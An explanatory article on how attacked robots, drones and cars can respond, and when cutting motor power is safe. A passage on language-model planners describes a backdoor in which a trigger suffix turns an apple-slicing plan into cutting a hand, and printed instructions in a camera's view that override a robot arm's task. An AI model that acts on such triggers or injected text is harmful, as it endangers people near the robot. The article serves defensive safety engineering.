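# How a compromised robot should respond to an attack, and why switching off its motors can be dangerous

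## What a compromised robot is and what it can do in response

A robot is compromised when an attacker controls or falsifies at least one part of its system: a sensor, the software, the link that carries its commands, an actuator, or the server that manages its fleet. An actuator is a part that moves the robot or applies force, such as a motor, a brake, a steering unit or a propeller drive. Someone who breaks into a robot can hurt people near it as well as steal or destroy data, and a robot in motion keeps moving while its software selects a response.

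A malfunction can look much like an attack. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that run on learned AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same error in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Unlike a malfunction, though, an attacker can pick the worst moment, strike several parts at once and exploit whatever the robot does next.

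### The control loop

One example is a four-propeller drone delivering a parcel across a town. Its autopilot, the onboard flight software, repeats four steps many times a second.

A drone's autopilot first reads its sensors. GPS gives position, a gyroscope gives the rate of rotation, an accelerometer gives acceleration, a magnetometer gives heading and a barometer gives altitude. The autopilot then estimates the drone's state, meaning its position, speed and tilt. Because no sensor is exact, it combines their readings, usually with an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from a model of how the drone flies and then corrects the prediction with the new readings. Next, a planner picks the next point on the route, and a controller compares the estimated state with the desired one and computes a correction from the current error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which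 the error is changing. The autopilot sends the correction to the motors, the drone moves, and the movement changes the next set of readings.

Because the control loop is closed, false data causes real motion. Suppose the drone is hovering in the right place and a rooftop transmitter shifts its GPS reading ten metres east. The filter moves the position estimate east, the controller computes an error that does not exist, and the propellers push the drone west, even though every component on board is working as designed. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) represents this kind of attack as *yᵃ = y + b*, where *y* is the unaltered reading and *b* is whatever the attacker chooses to add.

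### Where an attacker can sit

**Sensors deceived from outside.** The rooftop transmitter never touches the drone's code, so antivirus tools and signed software can't stop it. Sound can disturb a gyroscope, and magnetic fields a compass, also without touching the code. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, note that GPS spoofing has already hit military drones and ships outside the laboratory. They also cite an experiment that deceived a drone's gyroscope, accelerometer and magnetometer at once, even though the drone used sensor fusion, which should have exposed a single false sensor reading. The drone can still rely on its software, its motors and any sensor the attacker has not reached, once it has worked out which sensors those are. If the attacker has reached all of them, the drone can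 use only its flight model and its record of earlier states in place of sensor readings.

The command link carries new destinations, changes of mode and orders to land from a ground station to the drone. An attacker within radio range may be able to insert, alter or replay these messages. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., December 2026) describes three flaws that researchers found in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a password, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker cut off the real operator and keep them from taking back control. Spain's cyber security agency listed no fix. These are weaknesses rather than a recorded attack, but they show why a remote stop button is a poor last resort when the link is compromised. If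 only the link is compromised, the robot's sensors, state estimate and motors are still sound, but it cannot rely on any outside instruction, including an order to stop.

**The planning software or AI model.** In many newer robots, a language model turns a spoken request into a list of actions. Researchers at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in such a model, 24tv.ua reported in *Інженери змогли обманути робота так, щоб той відрізав пальці користувача*. When a request to slice an apple ended with the letters "CF", the plan's last step became cutting a hand, and the robot moved its plastic knife towards a plastic hand.

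An attacker may not even need access to the model. Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) covers two sets of tests. In one, researchers in Singapore placed printed instructions in view of a robot arm's camera. Across 5,670 trials on three models, some types of text, such as notes written as if by an authority, often overrode the real task. In the other, the American firm Robocurve gave five leading models control of two robot arms and asked for five dangerous actions, such as pouring water into a toaster. With clear images and no attack, the models attempted the action in 27% of trials. The rate rose to about 88% with blurred images, which a dirty lens could produce, and to 97% when the researchers had edited the images to disguise the objects.

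In the Binghamton case, the sensors are accurate and the arm moves exactly as planned, so a monitor that looks only for odd motion may find nothing. Beneath the model, the motion controller remains reliable, as do any limits on speed, force or location that the model cannot change. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) therefore treat the language model as an untrusted adviser. They found no independent check on meaning between the user's request and the motor command in the robot design they analysed.

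The **low-level motion controller** is the code that balances the drone. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes a known flaw in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. An input longer than the memory reserved for it overwrites the memory next to it, and a careful attacker can use that to redirect the program. Humanoid robots have similar problems. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports two separate ways to gain full control of the computer in a Unitree G1, one of them starting over Bluetooth. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly closes the Bluetooth route, though the researcher who found the flaw had not checked the fix.

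Here the sensors still measure correctly, but the attacker may control the code that reads them. Any response must come from the trusted base, the hardware and software assumed to be beyond the attacker's reach. Salehi and Pattabiraman include the hardware, the privileged software and their own recovery code in that base, and assume the attacker lacks full administrative control. Their method would therefore not be guaranteed to work against a takeover like the one on the G1.

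**The actuators.** An attacker can block commands to a motor or send false ones. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the security firm IOActive, describes a powered exoskeleton that accepted 177 Bluetooth commands, some of them for its motors, from up to 70 metres away and without authentication. IOActive's tests also showed that an outsider could attack a window-cleaning robot by switching off its suction motors while it worked.

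Cars have the same weak point. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2015 demonstration in which security researchers hacked a moving Jeep Cherokee, using a reprogrammed chip that could send instructions to the steering and brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A robot attacked this way has good sensors and software and can detect that it is not moving as commanded, but it has fewer ways to correct itself. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) therefore sets the goal of bringing the machine to states where the attacker can no longer interfere, along a route that does not expose it to further attack. This works only if such states exist and the machine can reach them with its remaining actuators.

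Many robots take commands and updates from their manufacturer's server. IOActive reported that one model of robot lawnmower had the same built-in password in every unit. Starting from a single mower, the testers reached the manufacturer's message server, which still had its default administrator login, and confirmed that they could command any of the 267 mowers connected to it. A robot whose server is compromised can still use its own sensors and onboard control, unless the attacker has already sent it a malicious update. It cannot rely on new software, remote commands or advice that comes through that server.

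Attackers move from these starting points to other parts of the robot. Feng and colleagues observe that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. What a robot can still rely on therefore depends on how well its builders separated its parts from each other.

### What a detector delivers

An attack detector outputs an alarm. For sensors, the detector usually reuses the Kalman filter. It subtracts the filter's predicted reading from the actual one and raises the alarm if the difference is too large or lasts too long.

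The alarm comes late, particularly when the attacker changes the readings slowly. A sudden ten-metre jump in the false GPS reading is obvious, but if the reading shifts by a few centimetres a second, the filter's estimate drifts with it and the difference between the two stays small. By the time the detector reacts, the drone may be far off course and the recent history in its memory may also be false. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, a survey by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), also describes attacks so well hidden that a detector never flags them.

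The detector is also sometimes wrong. Andersson and Dán note that engineers can measure how often it raises a false alarm by running it on attack-free data, but how often it misses an attack is harder to measure because they seldom have representative attacks to test it on.

An alarm often does not identify the cause. In Andersson and Dán's model, the detector flags a component of the estimate, such as position, and the attack may be in any sensor that feeds it. If the drone computes its position from GPS and a camera, an attack on either could have triggered the alarm. The start time of the attack may also be unknown. Detectors that monitor the software are better at locating the problem because they can identify the compartment of code where the program departed from its permitted path.

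Detection alone protects no one, because even a drone that detects an attack perfectly can still crash if it doesn't respond. Some detectors also have a harmful response built in. The standard defences against hijacked code end or halt the program, which is reasonable on a web server, but Salehi and Pattabiraman warn that doing this in mid-operation can crash a vehicle. Recovery has also been studied much less than detection. Lu and colleagues found only 30 relevant papers on recovery from 2014 to 2023.

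### The case against simply disabling the actuators

A compromised robot can respond by disabling its actuators, cutting their power or commands so that it coasts, falls or goes limp. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, calls this strategy naive and gives the examples of an autonomous car on a highway and a drone flying over a crowd. The car would become an obstacle in fast traffic, and the drone would drop onto people.

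He argues more generally that if a robot could not prevent an attack, it is already in a situation its behaviour was not intended for. A built-in reaction such as cutting the power depends on its designers' assumptions about where the robot will be and who will be near it, and a successful attack is evidence that some of their assumptions have failed. The robot therefore needs to work out an action that suits its actual surroundings, and if it cannot, someone must come and deal with it.

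Colledanchise makes the argument in a single paragraph and ran no experiment to support it, but the two examples are enough to show that disabling the actuators is not the right response for every robot. They do not show that it is wrong for most robots. His alternative also has a drawback that he does not discuss. Choosing a good action requires working sensors, a working planner and a processor that the attacker does not control, whereas cutting power may require only one working switch. In 2021 he wrote that planning far ahead in an uncertain, changing environment was well beyond the state of the art. The choice therefore depends on how dangerous the robot is without power and how much of it can still be relied on.

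### Safe state, fail-safe and fail-operational

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. A car driving normally is in a safe state by that definition. For a robot under attack, it is more useful to define a safe state more narrowly, as a condition the robot can stay in without active control and without endangering anyone. A drone on the ground with its propellers stopped meets this definition, but a hovering drone does not, because it is safe only while its control loop keeps working.

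A fail-safe system may stop doing its job after a fault, because stopping takes it to a safe state. A fail-operational system must keep working, though engineers disagree about how well and for how long. Stolte and colleagues reserve "fail-operational" for systems that keep full performance and use "fail-degraded" for those that continue at a reduced level, like a car engine in limp-home mode. Others call a system fail-operational if it keeps its core functions until it reaches a safe state. This looser definition suits robots better, since a damaged drone needs to land but not to deliver its parcel.

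A part and the machine it belongs to can have different labels. In one of Stolte and colleagues' examples, two motors steer a car with no mechanical link to the steering wheel. A motor that switches itself off when it develops a fault is fail-safe, but the car can still steer only if the other motor is strong enough. So it can be sensible to cut power to one suspect part of a machine even when cutting all power would be disastrous.

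They also say that each label holds only for a specific combination of faults. Car engineers often assume one fault at a time, which is reasonable when parts break independently. An attacker can cause several faults together, so a system that its makers correctly call fail-operational may not keep operating under attack.

### The response, in order

Suppose the detector flags the delivery drone's position as suspect while the drone is above a busy street. The software should first check the alarm, since a false one could force a healthy drone down among pedestrians. It can compare the GPS position with what the camera, the barometer and the flight model imply.

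If GPS is the one sensor that disagrees with the others, the next step is isolation, which means removing the suspected part from the control loop so that its output no longer affects the robot's motion. The receiver may keep producing readings, but the filter does not use them.

The drone then has to recover control. It can keep its normal controller and feed it a state estimate rebuilt from the remaining sensors and from states recorded before the attack. Or it can switch to a separate recovery controller, which takes over after an alarm and steers towards a safe state. Both options take time while the drone is flying, so in practice the first three steps overlap.

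A compromised robot that still has control needs a state to aim for. Lu and colleagues define recovery as bringing the machine from a state that fails a stated condition to one that meets it. In their example, a car has to park on the shoulder, and the condition is a sideways position between 9 and 10 metres and a speed of zero. For the drone, the condition might be a position over a clear patch of ground with nobody beneath. Once it has landed there, disabling the actuators is the right response.

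The last step is to call for help from a remote operator or what Colledanchise calls a rescue squad. This assumes that the robot has not yet done anything irreversible. If the attacker controls the command link, the robot has to call over another channel.

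## When cutting power to the motors is a safe response

Many robots can skip most of that sequence. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is already where it needs to be, and if its motors lose power it stops and stays there.

### The case for cutting power

Cutting power to the motors doesn't require diagnosing the attack or having a trustworthy sensor. A motor without power can't act on false commands, whichever part of the robot the attacker controls.

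The switch that cuts motor power can be placed where an attacker is unlikely to reach it. An engineer can wire a button to a relay on the motor supply with no software in between, so that once someone presses the button, malicious code can't close the relay. The response then relies on only a few trusted components, which a technician can test by pressing the button.

The wiring can also be set up so that a failure stops the motors. For example, a relay that needs a steady signal to stay closed will open if the signal wire breaks or the battery dies. False alarms do little harm, since someone only has to check the robot and restart it. An attacker may be able to trigger the stop on purpose, but on a machine that is safe without power, this interrupts work without injuring anyone.

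All of this assumes that the switch is independent. A stop command sent over the same network as ordinary commands, like the one on the Vision 60's control page, is no harder to attack than the rest of the robot.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the actuators immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then removes it once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under power, but leaves the power on afterwards.

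The standard calls a category 0 stop "uncontrolled", meaning only that the actuators have lost electrical power. According to a note to the definition, reproduced in *Stop Categories*, a post on the Chinese blogging site CSDN, the term does not indicate whether mechanical or hydraulic brakes are applied. One machine may therefore coast after a category 0 stop while another clamps its joints. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint on the company's arms brakes as fast as it can, which may pull the arm off its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system has a fault, since the system that would keep the arm on its path may then be unreliable.

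A category 1 stop relies on braking before the power is cut. ABB's *Product manual* for its IRC5 arm controller describes a stop in which the motors brake the arm and the drives lose power after about one second. If an attacker controls the motion software, the braking may never happen, and the only protection is the timer that cuts the power, provided it runs on separate hardware. An arm moving at two metres a second could then travel two metres or more before the power goes. Schneider Electric notes in its *Definitions* that the controlled braking in its drives' category 1 stop is not safety-relevant, so the part to rely on is the loss of power that follows.

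A category 2 stop is a poor response to an attack because the motors stay powered and the next false command can move them. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for shutdown when there is danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

### What makes a power cut safe

Cutting power to the motors only removes the robot's energy supply. Any energy the robot has already stored remains, any load it was holding up still needs support, and any path it was blocking stays blocked. This gives four conditions for a safe power cut.

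**The robot stays put without power.** It has to stand without active balancing, and on a slope it needs brakes that work without electricity. MiR's *Safety functions overview* describes the emergency stop on a wheeled warehouse robot as a category 0 stop with spring-applied brakes. A spring presses these brakes on and electricity holds them off, so cutting power engages them.

**The robot carries little energy, or has room to stop.** A moving robot has kinetic energy of ½*mv²*. For a 4 kg cleaning robot moving at 5 centimetres a second, that is about 0.005 joules, which is negligible. Raised weights, compressed springs and hot tools also hold energy. Cutting power can still be safe for a robot with a lot of energy if nobody is within reach while it slows down. Schneider Electric tells users to keep people out of the area while an unpowered machine coasts.

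Cutting power to the motors can be safe only if nobody depends on the robot's motion. Humanoids may one day help elderly people out of bed, as Prather and Keller expect in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Cutting power halfway through the lift could drop the person or pin them under the robot's arms.

**The stopped robot doesn't create a hazard by being in the way.** This depends on where the robot stops rather than on the machine. A warehouse robot that is harmless in an aisle may be a serious hazard if it stops across a fire exit.

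Cutting power to the motors is safe only if the robot then stays put and doesn't block anything. A drone in the air would fall, and a car in a motorway lane would block traffic.

### Industrial arms and a test-track car

A fenced industrial arm meets all four conditions. It is fixed to the floor, its brakes hold the joints, and the fence keeps people away while the arm stops. If the attacker may have reached the motion controller, a category 0 stop is the better choice, and it does not matter much if the arm swings off its path in an empty cell. If the alarm concerns only a camera or a planner, a category 1 stop puts less strain on the machine and is less likely to make the arm throw its load.

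Cutting power safely is harder when an arm is holding a load. The joints may lock while the gripper lets go, because a gripper that works by suction or motor force needs power to keep its hold. The obvious remedy is to cut power to the joints but keep the gripper powered. Locked joints can also be dangerous, since an arm that has pressed someone against a wall will keep them there.

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020), Gleirscher and Calinescu modelled a factory cell where an operator works beside an arm that carries parts to a spot welder. The existing cell made an emergency stop whenever a person approached the welder or reached into the workbench while the machines were active. Their safety controller instead chooses a response for each hazard. If the operator is close to the welding spot, it switches the welder off and holds the arm still under power. If the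 operator has only entered the guarded area, it switches the welder off and lets the arm continue at a speed that depends on how far away the person is. Cutting the welder's power is right because its sparks stop when the current does, while the arm, still powered, can keep hold of its part.

Holding the arm still under power is close to the category 2 stop that wenglor rules out in dangerous situations, except that a safety-rated monitor checks that the arm stays still. Gleirscher and Calinescu considered people in the wrong place, not attackers. Against an attacker, the powered hold is only as reliable as the monitor, which would have to run outside the compromised software and be able to cut the power if the arm moved.

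Cutting power to the motors can also be safe for a fast vehicle on an empty track, even though it carries far more energy. *AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes a one-fifth-scale research car that weighs almost 22 kg and reaches 90 km/h, when its kinetic energy is about 6,900 joules. A relay in the car passes the throttle signal to the motor only while it receives a good signal from the operator's handheld transmitter. The throttle signal stops if the operator opens the relay, the radio signal fails or the car loses power. This radio link bypasses the car's Wi-Fi and main computer. The operator can also switch to manual driving, or send a software message that stops every car in range at once.

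The relay cuts only the throttle signal. Goldfain and colleagues state that the car has no true emergency stop that disconnects actuator power, because one would be too large, expensive and power-intensive for the vehicle. That may be an advantage at speed, because someone can still steer and brake after the relay cuts the throttle. If the car lost all power, it would lose its steering and its powered front brake, and if friction slowed it by 2 metres per second squared, it would roll for more than 150 metres from top speed. However, the designers were planning for software and electronics failures, and an attacker who took over the radio link would control both the relay and the manual controls.

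### A cleaning robot that keeps working

A small cleaning robot is about the easiest case. It sits flat on the floor, moves slowly and supports nobody, so cutting its power is safe unless it stops where someone might trip over it. The drawback is that the cleaning is left unfinished. Wang, Tok and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation*, call halting the straightforward solution, then look for one that lets the robot finish the job.

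They first attacked an iRobot Create 2, a programmable floor robot to which they had added an onboard computer and an ultrasonic distance sensor. They broke in through its Wi-Fi and waited until the robot approached a wall. Then they replaced the falling distance readings with rising ones, like those a pet walking away would produce. The values were plausible, so the control program accepted them. The attack forced the robot to within 5 cm of an obstacle in all 30 trials.

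The detector Shade times the sensor's answers, which normally take 2 to 12 milliseconds but 200 or more when they come over the network. It also compares the readings with a stored record of where the walls and furniture are, and looks for unusual network traffic. Shade caught all 20 attacks in the test. It took 0.6 seconds on average to detect forged readings, but about 27 seconds to detect a silenced sensor, because nothing looked wrong until the robot came close to a wall and no warning arrived.

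The response, Remit, then works as follows:

1. The robot slows down, by 10% in the tests.
2. It steers by the stored record of obstacles instead of the suspect sensor.
3. It tries to reset the sensor and to block the attacker's network connection.
4. If something that is not in the record stands in its way, it plays a sound, waits one second and carries on.
5. It returns to normal once it has blocked the attacker or Shade no longer detects an attack.

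Under attack, the robot covered 4.1% less distance than in an undisturbed run and took 5.0% longer. That is a good result for this robot, and much better than abandoning the room. Carrying on after a one-second warning is acceptable at 45 millimetres a second, when the worst outcome is a bump, but it would be reckless for a heavy machine.

The defence also depends on software that the attacker might reach. Shade and Remit run alongside the control program on the robot's own computer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does not cover an attacker who plants malware in that program. Their own attack began by logging in to that computer, so an intruder with the same access could probably have switched both off. The stored record also goes out of date as soon as someone moves the sofa. Remit is therefore better as a first response, followed by a power cut if the robot does not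 regain a reliable sensor.

### Legged robots

A walking humanoid doesn't meet the requirement to stay put, because it balances by constantly adjusting its joints, which stop holding it up when the motors lose power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, from the safety-equipment vendor FORT Robotics, warns that the resulting fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

The average humanoid in the database that Prather and Keller used, which covers more than 160 models, is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If its centre of mass is about 80 cm up, it would lose roughly 500 joules of potential energy in a fall. Its kinetic energy when walking at one metre a second is only about 33 joules, so stopping it removes very little of the danger. A category 1 stop can cut power to an arm once the arm stops moving, but a humanoid also has to sit, kneel or otherwise lower itself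 first. Prather and Keller warn that a failed humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person under it, and that nearly all current models have hard shells.

The third generation of Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, began with only a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over if communication with the controller failed. Agility presents this as a design problem rather than an attack, though anyone able to jam the link could presumably have caused the same fall.

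The company next moved the safety functions on board. A safety PLC, a dedicated industrial computer separate from the main control system, can now intervene when the main system makes a bad decision. Digit also makes a category 1 stop if it loses communication. Agility Robotics announced these features in March 2025, together with an emergency stop button, and rated the PLC's safety functions at performance level d, the second highest of five reliability grades. The company still keeps every deployed Digit behind physical barriers, but it intends the fifth generation to work near people without barriers.

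This is better than simply cutting power, but it may still fail under attack. A controlled stop needs software that can keep the robot upright while it slows down, and Agility does not explain whether the safety PLC can do this itself or only tell the main system to. If an attacker has taken over the balancing software, as the flaws in the Unitree G1 would allow, a category 1 stop may not work and a category 0 stop topples the robot. The main protection is then distance. A humanoid that falls without bending reaches about its own height from where it stood, so people need to stay at least 1.6 metres away, and further if it might stagger first.

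Other makers try to soften the fall. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* explains that the emergency stop button on its four-legged robot, the RBQ, puts every joint into "High Damping". The joints resist being moved, so the legs do not go slack, and they accept no commands, so false ones have no effect. One way to get this resistance is to short a motor's terminals, so that its own rotation produces a braking current without a battery or software. Damping suits a four-legged robot better than a two-legged one, which can still tip over at the feet. Rainbow also tells users to allow up to about a metre for safety stops on flat ground, and more on slopes.

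The founder of the German firm Neura Robotics told the Wall Street Journal, in a story Mint carried as *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, that its 80 kg 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, folds down onto itself in a controlled collapse. The article cites no test results. Dexmate, an American company, avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics low in the base. Such a robot can pass the test that a walking one fails, as long as its arms aren't holding anything that would fall.

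There is no finished international safety standard for such machines. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the existing rules for driverless trucks exclude self-balancing robots, those for industrial robots leave out the risks of moving around, and those for service robots do not cover factories. Work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, was approved in May 2025. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028.

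The draft reached committee consultation in 2026. It applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as needing active control to stay balanced and possibly becoming unstable without power. ISO's public summary does not specify how these robots should stop. The draft covers only workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, so it excludes homes, where a falling humanoid is most likely to land on a toddler.

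## Why a car cannot simply be switched off in traffic

Unlike a walking humanoid, a car stays upright without power, but its speed and the traffic around it can make switching it off dangerous. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a 1,600 kg car has 720,000 joules of kinetic energy, about a hundred times as much as the AutoRally research car at top speed, and other vehicles may be following it.

### Cutting the drive, stopping in lane and pulling over

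"Shutting down" a moving car can mean that it loses drive power, stops in its lane under control, or pulls over to the side of the road.

A car that loses drive power coasts. With ordinary air drag and rolling resistance, a car freewheeling from 30 metres a second on a level road takes more than three minutes and over two kilometres to stop. The steering and brakes work as long as they have electrical power, so a driver or software can still choose where the car stops. But the driver behind gets little warning that the car is slowing, because the brake lights don't come on when a car is only coasting.

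Losing all electrical power is much worse, especially if nobody is driving. In most cars a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, and the brake pedal pushes fluid towards the brakes, so a human driver can still steer and stop, with more effort. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. Electric motors turn its steering and a computer commands its brakes, so without a backup supply and backup actuators it keeps rolling in whatever direction its wheels were pointing. The spring-applied brakes of the warehouse robot in the previous section would stop it, but they would also cause an emergency stop on a motorway whenever a fuse blew.

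In a controlled stop, the actuators stay powered. The car follows its lane while the brakes slow it down, and the brake lights and hazard lights warn the traffic behind. This requires data on where the lane goes over the next hundred metres or so and whether anything is in it. Once the car has stopped, it blocks the lane.

Pulling over removes that obstacle, but it takes longer. A car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway has to move sideways twice to reach the hard shoulder. If each move takes five seconds, the car travels 300 metres at 30 metres a second before it starts to brake. It also has to find gaps in the traffic beside and behind it, and confirm that the shoulder exists and is empty.

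Reaching the safest place to stop requires the most working parts, and a car that has just detected an attack may no longer be able to trust them all. If an attacker may be falsifying the side and rear sensors, the car can still stop in its lane, but it would have to change lanes without reliable information about the traffic around it. If the attacker can command the steering, the best option left may be to stop in a straight line using brakes the attacker can't access.

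### A stop from 30 metres a second

A car that brakes steadily at *a* m/s² from a speed of *v* m/s stops in *v/a* seconds and travels *v*²/(2*a*) metres. From 30 m/s, with moderate braking of 4 m/s², it takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres to stop.

Suppose a second car is following at the same speed, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard at 7 m/s². It travels 45 metres before the driver reacts and 64 metres while braking, 109 metres in all. That is slightly less than the first car's 112, but the second driver still could not safely follow bumper to bumper, because the first car is already slowing while the second driver is reacting.

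This is wrong because the gap shrinks before it grows. For the first 1.5 seconds the second car isn't slowing at all. After 3.5 seconds both cars are doing 16 metres a second, but the second has covered 91 metres and the first only 80.5. The driver behind therefore needs a gap of at least 10.5 metres at the start. The gap needed is very different for other stops, as this table shows. In every row, the second car brakes at 7 m/s², and both cars start at 30 metres a second unless the first is already stationary.

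| Car ahead | Driver behind | Smallest gap that avoids a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | Reacts in 1.5 s | 10.5 m |
| Brakes at 7 m/s² | Reacts in 1.5 s | 45 m |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | Reacts in 4 s | 72 m |
| Already stationary | Reacts in 1.5 s | 109 m |

A driver who keeps the commonly advised two-second gap is 60 metres behind, which is enough for both the gentle stop and the hard one if the driver is paying attention. A driver who looks at a phone for four seconds would hit the gently braking car at about 13 metres a second, or 46 km/h.

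The last row matters most for choosing between stopping in lane and pulling over, because it applies however gently the car stops. Every driver who arrives later has to see the stationary car from at least 109 metres away and realise that it isn't moving. On a wet road where a car can brake at only 4 m/s², that distance grows to about 158 metres, and a bend, the crest of a hill or a lorry in between can hide the stationary car until the driver is too close to stop. A controlled stop protects people only while the car is slowing down, and after that the danger depends on where the car stands and how long it stays there.

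### Minimal risk condition and minimal risk manoeuvre

The 2021 edition of J3016, the document in which the engineering society SAE International defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its current lane or do something more elaborate, for example leave the traffic lane or return to a depot. A Level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without a human driver.

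The minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that leads there. Under UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their own lane on motorways, the system performs this manoeuvre automatically if the driver ignores a request to take over, or if the system or the car has a severe failure. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond to the request. The car then slows down inside its lane with its hazard lights on, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², the figure in the example above. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder.

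Neither definition requires the car to end up somewhere safe. A minimal risk condition reduces the risk of a crash compared with driving on, so a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can qualify even though it is not in a safe state. Regulation 157 is written for cars with a driver in the seat who can drive away after the stop. A robotaxi has no such driver, so someone has to come to it or at least advise it remotely.

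The definitions are written for cars that fail or leave the conditions they were designed for. But an attacker could feed the car a picture of an empty hard shoulder just as it starts looking for one.

### The Jeep Cherokee: losing drive power under attack

In the 2015 Jeep demonstration, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a car with the driver's consent. The driver, the journalist Andy Greenberg, described the attack in *Wired* that July. From a house miles away, the researchers reached the Jeep's entertainment system over the mobile phone network, and from there they could send commands to other parts of the car.

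Greenberg was driving at 70 miles an hour, about 31 metres a second, on a motorway near St. Louis when hackers disabled the Jeep's transmission. The engine speed climbed when he pressed the accelerator, but the Jeep slowed to a crawl. He had just reached a long overpass with no hard shoulder, and a lorry was coming up behind him. He eventually rolled down an exit ramp and restored the transmission by switching the ignition off and on.

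This was a mild result for a hacked car, because the steering and brakes still worked and an alert driver was there to use them. It was still dangerous because the overpass had no shoulder, so the driver had nowhere to pull over. Later, in an empty car park, the researchers also disabled the brakes, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. A defence that responded to the attack on the overpass by cutting the drive would have had the same effect as the attack itself.

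Fiat Chrysler's recall closed the way in. It did not give cars a better response to an intruder who finds another one.

### The Cruise crash: pulling over when the car should have stayed put

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath it. The crash did not involve an attack on the car.

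According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the car then tried to pull over and travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour before its final stop. It dragged the woman underneath it, and she was seriously injured. Cruise's lawyers later hired the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane is a sensible response to a minor side impact, but it was a terrible one with a person under the car.

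The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change their software so they would stay where they were after certain collisions instead of pulling over.

Whether a car should stop where it is depends on the road. In this crash, the car was already stationary on a city street, where the danger from behind was far smaller than at motorway speed, so pulling over gained little. On an unlit motorway, pulling over can be the better choice. But the crash shows that pulling over safely depends on the car correctly identifying what has just happened. A detector under attack can also get this wrong, and an attacker may be able to choose which mistake it makes.

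### Wuhan, 31 March 2026: a hundred cars at once

Wuhan, in central China, is the largest fully driverless operating area for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. At about nine in the evening on 31 March 2026, people there began calling the traffic police about robotaxis standing in the road, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. At least 100 cars had stopped, a traffic police officer said in a video cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Some stood on the city's ring roads, which are elevated and have no traffic lights.

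The police gave "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause and did not explain it. A hundred days later, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, said the cars had lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped each car where it was. The commentary names no source. Neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and Baidu had still not done so when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) appeared on 5 September.

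The cloud explanation is still plausible. A hundred cars do not develop separate faults on the same evening, so the faults must have had a common cause, and the server and the network are obvious candidates. Customer service also told one passenger that the problem was a network fault, according to a Chinese newspaper interview quoted in FintecDaily. However, a faulty update sent to the whole fleet could have had the same effect, and that passenger's screen showed only a message about an abnormality in the driving system.

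None of these accounts suggests an attack, so the Wuhan incident belongs with the malfunctions, although the investigators have not published their findings. If the cloud explanation is right, an attacker could have caused the same stop by taking down the server or blocking the connection, without breaking into any of the cars.

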